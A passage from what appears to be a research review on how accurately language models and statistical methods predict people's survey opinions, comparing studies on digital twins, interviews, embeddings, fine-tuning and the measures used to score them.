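The fully trained model scored 0.76 on the most common quarter of combinations of known opinions and 0.64 on the least common quarter. Worrying about climate change but distrusting scientists, for example, is a less common combination. An assistant that relied on such a model would guess least accurately about people with the most unusual combinations of opinions.

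### Problems with the reported scores

The paper's formulas contain apparent mistakes. The formula for the real group's answers raises e to the power of the number of people who chose each option. A similar formula makes sense for the model, because exponentiating the logarithm of a probability gives back the probability. But if 60 people chose A and 50 chose B, exponentiating those counts would give A about 22,000 times as much weight as B, and the group would look unanimous. The text describes ordinary counting, so this may be only a misprint.

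The scores for the uniform guess are a more serious problem. They range from 0.27 to 0.35, but under the paper's own definition a uniform guess must score at least 0.5, even if the group is unanimous, so the misprint can't explain the discrepancy. Suh and colleagues found a distance of 0.178 for a uniform guess on questions from the same dataset, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.82. In one passage, Zhang and colleagues also name a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the basis of comparison.

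The published scores must therefore be on some other scale. If the researchers used the same scale throughout, the methods can still be ranked, with training beating prompting in every case and prompting usually beating giving no opinion. But a score of 0.61 does not mean the model was 61% right, and nobody can safely compare it with a score from another paper.

### Learning a position for each person

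Kim and Lee predict individual answers and use a language model only to process the wording of the questions. They represent every question, person and survey year by an embedding, which is a list of numbers (50 in their case) that places similar things close together.

The question embedding comes from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train one extra layer to compress its 4,096-number representation of a question to 50 numbers. The embeddings for people and years start out random. Training adjusts the embeddings to reduce errors in predicting answers the researchers already have, and people with similar answers end up close together. A person's embedding is much like the position θ in a latent-factor model, except that it has 50 dimensions and the question's wording helps determine how each dimension affects the answer.

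The program joins the three embeddings into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through three "cross layers":

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

Here W and b are numbers the program learns, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item. The multiplication lets the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, being conservative might affect someone's answer about vaccine mandates much more during a pandemic. Further layers turn the result into a probability that the person agrees. Kim and Lee reduce every question to two sides, so the program does not distinguish "agree" from "strongly agree".

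The table shows the ranking scores from the three tests and the share of predicted national percentages that came within five points of the survey's figure. Guessing would give a ranking score of 0.5.

| Missing from the training data | Ranking score for individuals | National figures within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| All answers from one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
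| All answers from every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

When only one year is missing, the program can learn from other years how the question relates to people's outlooks. It does not depend on near-duplicates of the question, since 72.8% of its predictions were still within five points after the researchers removed whole blocks of related questions. The researchers also compared its estimates of past support for same-sex marriage with independent polls. Their survey data on this question began in 2006, but the estimates closely followed the rise in support that other pollsters had recorded since 1992.

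When a question has no answers yet, the program has only the wording to go on, and its national figures become unreliable. Only 34.3% were within ten points. The ranking score of 0.701 is more encouraging, though it partly reflects predictions about which statements are popular. In the missing-year test, Kim and Lee shuffled the embeddings between people so that each prediction used the wrong person's outlook, and the score fell only from 0.857 to 0.720. Shuffling the questions reduced it to 0.509, which is almost chance, while shuffling the years hardly changed it.

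Even the unanswered questions resembled others in the survey. Kim and Lee caution that their results do not show how well the program would predict opinions in a new area, such as attitudes to Korean pop music.

### When the language model helps

A language model contributes most when there are few or no answers to the target question. Kim and Lee compared their program with matrix factorisation, which finds patterns in a table of people and answers without using the wording of the questions. When scattered answers were missing, matrix factorisation scored 0.856, almost as high as their program's 0.868. When whole years of answers were missing, the gap widened to 0.807 against 0.862. (Another passage gives these scores as 0.728 and 0.829, a still wider gap.) For questions without any answers, the score depended heavily on the choice of language model, rising from 0.573 with a small model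 to 0.701 with Alpaca.

The researchers also prompted GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, with each person's demographic details and ten of their other answers. It correctly predicted 70.3% of scattered missing answers, compared with 78.7% for the trained program. On questions without any answers, GPT-4o did slightly better, with 70.3% against 67.2%. But the researchers had given it the ten answers that correlated most strongly with the target, which nobody could identify for a new question without people's answers to it.

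Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found a similar pattern when they used demographic facts to predict opinions and health. They combined the predictions with real survey answers to make the survey's averages more precise. For opinions, ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys improved precision as much as interviewing 7.5% more people would have, compared with 2.8% more for the best language model.

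But the statistical models need earlier answers to train on. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at about 0.44 with the real ratings. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after 1,000. For this question, the language model therefore predicted nearly as well as a statistical model trained on a survey of 1,000 people, but a larger survey would have made it unnecessary.

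### Adjusting the language model for each person

Researchers can also store a person's outlook in the language model's own parameters. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, first fine-tune a model on everyone's survey answers. They then break the resulting change in the model into a set of shared directions and learn, for each person, how strongly to apply and mix them. In simplified form, the parameters for person u are:

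Wᵤ = W₀ + U(Σ + Cᵤ)Vᵀ

W₀ is the original model. U and V contain the shared directions, Σ sets their usual strength, and Cᵤ is the person's own adjustment. The full method also adds a small personal correction outside the shared directions. Because people share most of the change, storing each person's part takes less than 2% of the space that a separate set of adjustments would. Training on one person's 20 to 40 answers takes a minute or two.

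On a Pew survey about trust in science, a version of Llama-2 adjusted in this way predicted 79.7% of answers correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5 prompted with the five most relevant of the person's other answers. Little of this advantage came from the personal adjustment, since the best version of Llama-2 with only shared fine-tuning reached 77.8%. On the General Social Survey, which covers many more topics, GPT-5 predicted 51.1% correctly and the personalised Llama-2 39.7%. The method may therefore be better at predicting a person's answers from their other answers on the same topic than from answers on different topics.

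### Training on large collections of surveys and advertisements

Suh and colleagues assembled SubPOP, a training set of 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Democrats and college graduates. The prompt names a group and asks a question, and training adjusts the model until its letter probabilities match the group's real percentages. The training penalty is the sum over all options of:

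p_people × log(p_people / p_model)

The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose, so the model can't succeed by predicting only the majority view. The distance between Llama-2 7B's predictions and the real answers was 0.163 when the researchers trained it on each group's most common answer, and 0.106 when they trained it on the full percentages.

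With prompting alone, the base version of the same model had a distance of 0.173, barely better than the 0.178 of a uniform guess. Randomly resampling the real respondents gave a distance of 0.031. Training also improved predictions on the General Social Survey, where the distance fell from 0.206 to 0.121, and for age groups that the training data did not include. Training on a quarter of the data gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that another of their models, Mistral-7B, would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07.

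SubPOP also tested whether the model had learned differences between groups or had just become more lifelike in general. Among real people, groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. The trained model reproduced this pattern, even for education levels missing from its training data, while the prompted base model did not. A similar test would have helped to interpret the gains from rejection sampling. However, SubPOP's test concerns demographic and political labels, and SubPOP does not train a model to predict opinions from answers on other topics.

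Surveys are expensive, so Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, trained models on advertising data instead. They collected about 1.5 million advertisements from Meta's public Ad Library, which lists the age, sex and region of the people who saw each one. They turned these into 50 million training examples. In some, the model had to predict which group an advertisement reached most, and in others it had to write an advertisement for a given group or rewrite one to suit a different group.

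The method assumes that groups with similar responses to advertisements have similar opinions. Across pairs of American regions, similarity in advertising data correlated strongly with similarity in survey answers (0.87), and the correlation was 0.65 for groups defined by age and sex. But the data record who saw an advertisement, which depends partly on whom the advertiser paid to reach. Bhattacharyya and colleagues corrected for the size of each group but not for this targeting. If a gun shop pays to reach men in Texas, the data will make Texan men look interested in guns even if they aren't.

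Training produced modest gains. On a set of 14,554 Pew questions, the similarity between Llama-2 7B's answers and the American public's rose from 83.6 to 85.2 out of 100. On surveys from March to August 2023, after the model's original training data ended, similarity rose from 83.0 to 84.4. On those later surveys, the 70-billion-parameter version improved only from 84.9 to 85.2.

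## How accurately individuals are predicted, and which information about them helps

An assistant has to be right about the opinions of the particular person it is talking to. The two largest studies of individual predictions seem to disagree about whether more information about a person makes the predictions more accurate. Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the predictions.

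### Normalised accuracy

The most direct measure is the share of questions on which the predicted answer exactly matches the person's. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, surveyed 1,052 American adults twice, two weeks apart. Participants gave the same answer both times on about 80% of the questions. GPT-4o, given the transcript of a long interview with each participant, matched about 66% of the answers. Dividing 0.66 by 0.80 gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.83.

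Predictors that know nothing about the individual also score well, which makes that result less impressive. Picking options at random matched 35% of the answers in this study, for a normalised accuracy of 0.44. Giving everyone the most common answer matched 59%, or 0.75. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.75 to 1.

### Accuracy without telling people apart

Some researchers give partial credit for near misses. They divide the average distance between predicted and real answers by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from one. If 60% of people answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, 20% answer 3 and 20% answer 5, a program that always guesses 4 is off by one step for 40% of people. Its average error is 0.4 steps, a tenth of the four-step scale, so its accuracy is 0.90 even though it predicts the same answer for everyone.

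A program that tries to tell these people apart can do worse. Suppose it predicts the right number of 3s, 4s and 5s among 100 people but assigns them imperfectly:

| Predicted answer | Really 3 | Really 4 | Really 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

These predictions are exactly right about 52 people, compared with 60 for the constant guess, and their accuracy is 0.88 rather than 0.90. Yet they contain information that the constant guess lacks, since nobody predicted to answer 5 actually answered 3. Correlation captures this by measuring how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real answers across people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Here the correlation is 0.4, while a constant guess has none.

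Correlation has the opposite weakness. A program that places everyone exactly one step too low on the answer scale has a perfect correlation with people's actual answers but never gives the right one. Knowing only that a user favours new building more than most people do might be enough for choosing what to explain first, but not for writing to the council in their name.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where more information about people raised correlation much more than accuracy. For a measure of feeling a lack of control, predictions from demographic facts had a correlation of 0.105 with people's answers and an accuracy of 0.892. When the model also had hundreds of each person's earlier answers, the correlation rose to 0.555 and the accuracy to 0.907.

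Researchers also calculate correlations either across people on one question or across questions for one person, and the two methods can give very different results. General knowledge raises the second kind of correlation, because a program that predicts high answers to the questions that usually get them will do well for almost anyone. When Park and colleagues had a model predict how participants would play five games for money, predictions from demographics had a correlation of 0.56 with each person's choices across the games. When people were compared within each game, the average correlation was 0.04.

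### Demographics against relevant opinions

In an early study, *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) compared different kinds of personal information. They used the survey answers in OpinionQA and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now long outdated. For each of 15 topics, they sampled 100 people, gave the model up to 16 of each person's answers on that topic, and tested it on the rest. They counted both exact matches and looser ones, where "very likely" and "somewhat likely" count as the same answer.

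| Information in the prompt | Exact match | Looser match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% | 62% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 65% |
| Eight most relevant opinions | 52% | 68% |
| Demographics, ideology and all known opinions | 51% | 69% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight most relevant opinions | 54% | 70% |

Eight opinions alone were more useful than demographics and ideology together, and adding them to that information raised exact matches by seven points. The model did best when the researchers picked the opinions worded most like the target question. Using more opinions was not better, and three picked this way did nearly as well as eight (53%). An assistant with a long record of a user's remarks may likewise do better with a few relevant ones than with all of them.

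A model given only people's demographics has no grounds for predicting different answers from two people who share all of them, but such people don't always agree. Hwang and colleagues compared pairs of respondents with identical demographic traits, using a measure that is 0 when two people agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. The typical pair scored around 0.4 or 0.5.

All of the known opinions in this experiment were on the same topic as the target question, so the seven-point gain doesn't show whether knowing a person's opinions on one topic helps predict their opinions on another.

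### Past beliefs on a debating site

Malone and colleagues tested a wider range of beliefs, using votes from Debate.org, a website where users argued about anything from the existence of God to the value of bishops in chess and voted for the side they agreed with. The researchers turned the votes of 5,775 users into statements such as "I agree with the following: Euthanasia should be legal." They treated the oldest 80% of each user's statements (about 16 on average) as known and had nine small open models predict the rest. They also removed known statements that were nearly the same as one to be predicted.

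Their measure, macro F1, penalises a model for always predicting the more common answer. It is the average of two scores, one for "agree" and one for "disagree". Each score combines how often the model is right when it predicts that answer with the share of people who gave that answer whom it predicts correctly. If 70% of people agree and the model always predicts "agree", its accuracy is 70% but its macro F1 is 41%.

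| Information in the prompt | Average of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Past beliefs | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.5 |

These scores are modest. Demographics and past beliefs were about equally useful, and using both was little better than using either alone. The three strongest models did better with past beliefs than with demographics, while three of the others did worse, so it may take a more capable model to use a list of loosely related beliefs.

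The results varied widely by topic. Replacing demographics with past beliefs brought little or no improvement on politics but helped a great deal on cars and travel. Malone and colleagues explain this by the closer connection between politics and social identity. A simpler reason is that their "demographics" also included each user's political and religious ideology, in the user's own words. A label like "libertarian" already summarizes many of a user's political opinions, so a list of those opinions adds little, but the label is almost no help in predicting which cars the user likes.

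Many demographic baselines include a few broad opinions, which makes them harder to beat. Park and colleagues include party and ideology in theirs, and Peng and colleagues add religion and how often people attend services. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which aims to predict attitudes to retirement in several countries, separates demographics from opinions more cleanly. Its demographic agents have only a person's age, country, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. Its "survey-anchored" agents also have about 175 of that person's survey answers.

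### Two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues collected far more about each person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story, work, health, money, religion and politics. The average participant said about 6,500 words. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played the games for money. The researchers borrowed the interview script from an existing project so they could not tailor it to the test. They also dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words, which left 150.

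They first used GPT-4o, then repeated the work in a November 2026 revision with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. The table gives the share of exact matches, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, party and ideology | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
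| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the participants' answers. Given demographics, Opus 5.5 did one point better than this baseline and GPT-4o did worse, though the baseline has the advantage of using the participants' actual answers. The participants' own consistency was 79.5%, about 20 points above the baseline. Opus 5.5 closed about 5% of that gap with demographics, half with the interview, and two-thirds with the interview and survey answers combined.

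The paragraph participants wrote about themselves was no more useful for prediction than demographics, although it resembles the short profile a user might write for an assistant. In one of the study's examples, a participant mentions a working-class family, sports, nature and restaurants, which gives a fair impression of the person but doesn't reveal what they think about public spending.

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text would include about 1,300 words from the participant, which a regular user of an assistant could easily type in a week. Replacing the transcripts with bullet points barely lowered accuracy, from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the model was relying mostly on what people said rather than how they said it.

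The newer model improved every kind of prediction by about four points, including those from demographics alone. Adding the interview improved both models' predictions by nine points, so the newer model did not get noticeably more out of the personal data.

### What the interviews revealed

Some of these successes involved very little prediction. For example, a participant who says they have been on disability for 17 years has largely answered whether they have a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and label whether each survey question's answer was stated or implied. By these labels, the participant in a typical transcript stated the answer to about 10% of the questions, and stated or implied the answer to 41%.

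Opinions were much less likely to come up than facts. The transcripts contained explicit answers to only 2% of the questions on political attitudes and voting and 1% of those on social and moral attitudes. Including implied answers raised these figures to 26% and 24%. Some implied answers required real extrapolation. For example, the model inferred a participant's view on the death penalty from their remark that they were very liberal in almost all situations and cared about social justice.

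Even on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, predictions from interviews were five points more accurate than predictions from demographics, about half the overall gain. The researchers can't fully explain this remaining advantage, which is the part of their result closest to predicting a person's view on a topic they have never mentioned.

Personal data did not help predict how people played the games. The average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 when predicting each game's average for everyone. No one said in their interview how they would play. A two-hour interview about someone's life and values is apparently little help in predicting how much money they will give to a stranger.

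### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Peng and colleagues reached a less encouraging result with even more data on each person. They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*). They created a digital twin of each person by putting that person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They then ran 19 further studies on samples of these people and on their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, attitudes to hiring algorithms, and the judged creativity of ideas. Some of the studies were entirely new, so their results could not have been in the model's training data.

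The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on the measure that gives credit for near misses. Random answers scored 0.629, and when people answered a different set of questions twice, their second answers matched their first with a score of 0.817. The full twins were only slightly more accurate than a model given 14 demographic facts, and chance could easily account for the difference (p = 0.37). In the abstract of the 2026 *Science Advances* version, reproduced by The Living Library, the researchers call the twins only modestly more accurate than the same model without any personal data.

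The extra data did improve the correlation across people, but only to an average of 0.197. That is weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Still, the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and statistically significant for 128 of those. The twins' predictions slightly reflected who would answer higher than whom, but this rarely made the predictions correct.

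### Why the two studies differ

Park and colleagues found that rich personal data raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points, while Peng and colleagues found almost no gain. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, gained as much from the interviews as Opus 5.5 did. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and none of them did better overall than plain GPT-4.1.

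Some of the difference comes from how the studies measure accuracy. Peng and colleagues' study gives credit for near misses, which raises everyone's score and leaves only 0.19 between random answers and people's own consistency, compared with about 0.44 in Park and colleagues' study. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the retest figure of 0.817 gives a normalised accuracy of 0.92, equal to the best result for Opus 5.5. But random answers would score 0.77, the same as Opus 5.5 scored with demographics. Normalised accuracies are therefore not comparable between studies that define accuracy differently.

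Differences in measures don't fully explain the different results, because the correlations across people differ too. For survey questions with ordered options, Park and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.57 for predictions from interviews, compared with 0.76 for participants' own repeated answers. They estimate the correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually somewhat higher than the correlation between the answers themselves, but 0.57 is still far above 0.2.

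The most likely explanation is how far the known answers are from the target questions. When Park and colleagues predicted a survey answer, the model could see most of the person's other answers to the same survey. For example, it might know what someone thought about sex between teenagers when predicting their view of sex before marriage, which is interpolation or close to it. In Twin-2K-500, 279 of the 500 questions are about personality, 85 test cognitive abilities, and most of the rest are about economic choices and well-known biases in reasoning. Apart from party and ideology, the dataset has no block of questions about politics or policy, so predicting someone's view of hiring algorithms from it means extrapolating a long way.

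The pattern across topics partly fits this explanation. The twins predicted answers about personality relatively well and about politics badly. But they also did well on how people relate to technology, which has no obvious connection to the known questions.

Conventional statistical models provide better evidence. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, to predict each outcome from the same 500 answers. It needed the real answers of about 180 other people to match the twins, and with 650 people its correlation was still below 0.29. If a method trained on hundreds of people's answers to the target question can't do much better, the known answers probably contain little information about it. Park and colleagues ran a similar test. Their decision trees reached 72.6%, about the same as Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers, and needed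 about 200 people's answers to match a language model given the interviews alone. In both studies, the language model did about as well as a statistical model trained on about 200 people, but the studies differed in how much the known answers revealed.

Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests on 200 participants, to check whether a model's predictions resemble the person or just the generic answers it gives for a typical person. When the model was given demographics, its predictions matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the person's real answers 61% of the time. When it was given interviews and survey answers, its predictions matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. Rich data can therefore make a model's predictions less generic, at least when the data are relevant to the questions.

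Peng and colleagues never asked people the 164 outcome questions a second time, so we don't know how stable their answers were. If the participants would have answered quite differently on another day, as Converse's respondents did, no predictor could have achieved a high correlation, and the twins may be better than they look. The two studies also differ in their participants and most of their questions, so the effect of distance can't be separated cleanly from the effects of those differences. A direct test would keep the people and the target questions the same and remove the known answers step by step, starting with those most closely related to the targets.

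### Adding other people's answers

The most accurate predictions came from a model that had also learned from other participants. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on some participants' interviews and answers and tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, about four points short of people's own consistency. Fine-tuning with demographics instead of interviews gave only 62.2%, so training did not make up for knowing little about the person.

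Fine-tuning a separate adjustment for each user seems to help less than training on everyone's answers. In Li and colleagues' Aplaud, the personal adjustments added only about two points to the result of that shared training. So most of the benefit of training may come from learning how people in general answer the questions, while the facts about an individual can stay in the prompt.

Qwen had learned from hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions it was predicting. When no such answers exist, as with a newly proposed law, the prompted models' accuracy is a better estimate of how well a model would predict someone's opinion.

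Park and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because three of them later co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterwards.

### Whose answers are easier to predict

Models predict some people better than others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They suggest the model's training text may represent some of these groups better.

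Predictions can be less accurate for some groups partly because people in those groups answer less consistently. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions based on demographics were 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. The gap between education levels also fell, from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

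### Getting several answers right at once

An assistant that acts for someone will often need to predict more than one of their opinions. If each prediction is right 73% of the time and the errors are independent, five predictions will all be right only about 20% of the time. On the same assumption, people who repeat 80% of their answers when asked again would repeat all five about a third of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the chance of getting all five right could be higher or lower.

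Scores for single questions don't show whether a person's predicted answers fit together. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A program could invent a population in which half answer yes only to the first question and half answer yes only to the second. The totals for each question would be exactly right, but no invented person would give the same pair of answers as a real one.

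Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem in simulated respondents. They gave six models a few facts about a person, such as sex and age, and had each model answer 100 survey questions. For each question, they showed the model up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. They then measured how far real people's full sets of answers were from the nearest simulated set, and divided this by the distance between real people and their nearest real neighbours. To ignore outliers, they used the distance that 95% of people fall within. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another real sample would be.

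On two American surveys, the models' ratios ranged from 1.20 to 1.37. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real percentages gave lower ratios of 1.16 and 1.25. A statistical model that also reproduced the links between pairs of questions came closest to real people, with 1.04 and 1.09. However, the researchers had fitted both the random draws and the statistical model to the same respondents they were trying to match. With a stronger model such as GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning, or a full record of the simulated person's earlier answers, some simulations matched or slightly beat the random draws, but none matched the statistical model.

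## What the model reasons from

We can't tell from a correct prediction how the model made it. When the user who opposes gun restrictions asks about the apartment law, a model could predict their view in at least four ways.

The model could rely on similar wording. If the user once agreed that owners should decide what happens on their property, it could give a matching answer to a similarly phrased question about zoning without knowing anything about politics. It could also rely on a stereotype, classing the user as a conservative and giving the typical conservative answer. It could use correlations between particular opinions, learned from training text in which many opponents of gun control talked about housing. Or it could infer an underlying value, such as a dislike of government interference, and work out what that value implies for zoning law.

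These routes overlap, since an opinion on guns can reveal a group, a value or both. But they should succeed and fail in different places:

| Route | Known opinions that should help most | Where predictions should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Those phrased like the target question | Related topics that people discuss in different words |
| Group stereotype | Those that reveal the person's group | People who disagree with their group |
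| Learned correlations | Those that go with the target opinion among real people | New topics and unusual combinations of views |
| Underlying values | Those that reveal what the person cares about | People who draw different conclusions from the same value |

### Predicting answers from the wording of questions

Some survey answers correlate simply because the questions mean similar things. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will probably say the same of "Tomorrow is Tuesday". Less obviously, someone who says they like working at a company will probably also say they don't want to quit. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) call this idea the semantic theory of survey response in *Predicting Survey Responses*. The theory can't predict a person's first answer, but it holds that the first answer partly determines the later ones.

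Arnulf and colleagues used text-analysis programs, much simpler than today's language models, to score how similar in meaning questions were in several workplace surveys. They checked how well these scores predicted the correlations between people's answers. In a leadership questionnaire that 1,649 people completed, similarity explained 79% of the variation in the correlations across 990 pairs of questions. This rose to 86% when the analysis also included which part of the questionnaire each question came from. In two other surveys, similarity alone explained 53% and 47%. The programs worked on English text, while the leadership questionnaire was in Norwegian. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* points out that patterns that carry over between languages may conceal real cultural differences.

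The percentages measure variation in correlations, not the share of answers predicted correctly. The programs had trouble distinguishing "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so the researchers used leadership theory to decide which correlations should be negative. On a personality test, similarity explained only 0.4% of the variation.

### Language models against a simple rule

*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) tests whether language models do more than match wording. It uses two surveys of just over 20 questions each, one of 500 people about self-driving cars and one of 426 about light electric vehicles. Three models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small) received 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers and predicted the rest.

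The competing rule used embeddings that place sentences with similar meanings close together. It turned each possible answer into a sentence, compared it with the person's known answers, and picked the option closest to any of them. It did not use other people's answers.

The table shows which models beat the rule by a statistically significant margin.

| Known answers | Self-driving cars (public data) | Light electric vehicles (unpublished data) |
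|---|---|---|
| 20% | All three | None |
| 50% | All three | Gemini and GPT |
| 80% | All three | Gemini |

The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. With half of the answers known, the better version of the rule scored about 0.4 on both surveys, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.62 in a check on 100 respondents. When the researchers told the models to contradict each person's earlier answers, the scores fell to between −0.33 and −0.45. The models were therefore using the known answers, although a program that only matched wording could have done so too.

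Each survey covers a single subject, so the models were interpolating between related questions, where similar wording should help most. A typical task was to predict whether someone would trust a self-driving car after learning that they intended to use one. Even here, the models usually did better than a rule that uses no knowledge of people, so similar wording can't be the whole explanation. But they had no clear advantage over the rule on the less familiar subject when given only about four known answers.

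The models may have done better on the self-driving car survey because they had already seen its data, which anyone can download. The data on light electric vehicles were never online. The rule did about equally well on both surveys, so the wording of the questions doesn't easily explain the difference. But researchers have also written far more about attitudes to self-driving cars, and a model could have learned the general pattern from their articles without seeing this dataset. The light electric vehicle survey wasn't completely unknown either, since an article about it appeared in 2023. Two surveys are too few to tell these explanations apart.

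An assistant that has memorised how people answered old questions about housing may do very well on a test that reuses those questions, but much worse at predicting their opinions of a law nobody has asked them about yet.

### Connections that wording misses

Wording can mislead, because two opposite opinions may differ by a single word. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) changed an embedding so that the closeness of two beliefs depended on whether people hold them together. They used 197,306 votes from Debate.org, which Malone and colleagues also studied.

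Researchers trained a small language model on sets of three beliefs: a starting belief, one that its holders often share, and one from the opposing side. Training moved the shared belief closer to the starting belief and the opposing one farther away. Before training, the model placed the shared belief closer in only 37.6% of the test sets, which is worse than guessing. After training, it did so in 67.4%.

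The researchers predicted a user's vote in a new debate by averaging the embeddings of the user's known beliefs and choosing the side nearer to that average. This was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the original embedding before training and 53.2% for always choosing the more popular side. Learning which beliefs go together therefore improved accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

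The distances also indicated which predictions to trust. Lee and colleagues compared how far the user was from the two sides:

d* = (distance to farther side − distance to nearer side) / distance to nearer side

If the distances are 10 and 11, d* is 0.1, and the user is about equally likely to choose either side. If they are 10 and 25, d* is 1.5, and users almost always chose the nearer side. When both sides were far from everything the user had said, accuracy fell to chance. An assistant could use a measure like this to recognise when it should not guess.

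In *Beyond Demographics*, only related beliefs improved the predictions. An early ChatGPT model was off by an average of 1.70 points on a six-point scale with demographics alone, 1.34 with a related belief added, and 1.67 with an unrelated belief added. To check whether the model was just repeating the rating it had been given, the researchers stated each known belief in two opposite ways, for example that it is certainly true that states with stricter gun laws have fewer gun deaths and certainly false that they have more. The error rose only slightly, from 1.34 to 1.41.

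The size of the effect depended on the subject. For paranormal beliefs, such as talking to the dead and souls leaving the body, giving the model a related belief cut its error from 2.58 to 1.26. These beliefs are also similar in meaning, so wording could explain much of the gain. For partisan beliefs, which cover subjects as different as gun laws, the climate and the federal deficit, the error fell only from 1.41 to 1.34, perhaps because the demographics already included political leaning.

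Answers to personality tests are harder to explain by wording, since Arnulf and colleagues' similarity scores failed on one such test. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models 816 people's answers to 20 personality questions and had them predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires, on topics such as stress and coping. The predicted answers correlated with one another in much the same pattern as the real ones, and the models did better than a program based on similarity of meaning.

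The models also exaggerated the correlations. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a real correlation of 0.30 would typically become about 0.43. Liu and colleagues argue that the models leave out the random noise in people's answers, and they found somewhat stronger correlations among participants who answered more slowly. But stereotyping would have the same effect. If a model predicts that an anxious person will be anxious in every respect, its simulated people will be more consistent than real ones.

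### A written explanation of a prediction

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a direct view of the route they take. Malone and colleagues publish an example. The prompt describes a married 23-year-old man, libertarian in politics and agnostic in religion, and lists four of his known beliefs:

- He disagrees that some cryptids (legendary animals such as Bigfoot) are real.
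- He agrees that the X-Men of the films would defeat the films' Avengers.
- He disagrees that humans are the main focus of God.
- He agrees that people should rely more on logic than on faith.

The model must predict whether a user agrees that a God is needed to explain the creation of the universe. It writes that he has expressed atheistic views and prefers logic to faith. Citing his "established atheism", it predicts that he will disagree.

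The prediction is sensible, but the explanation misstates the evidence. It describes him as an atheist, while his profile lists him as agnostic. It also describes him as rejecting propositions about God's existence, but the only statement about God concerned whether humans are God's main focus. Many believers would reject that too.

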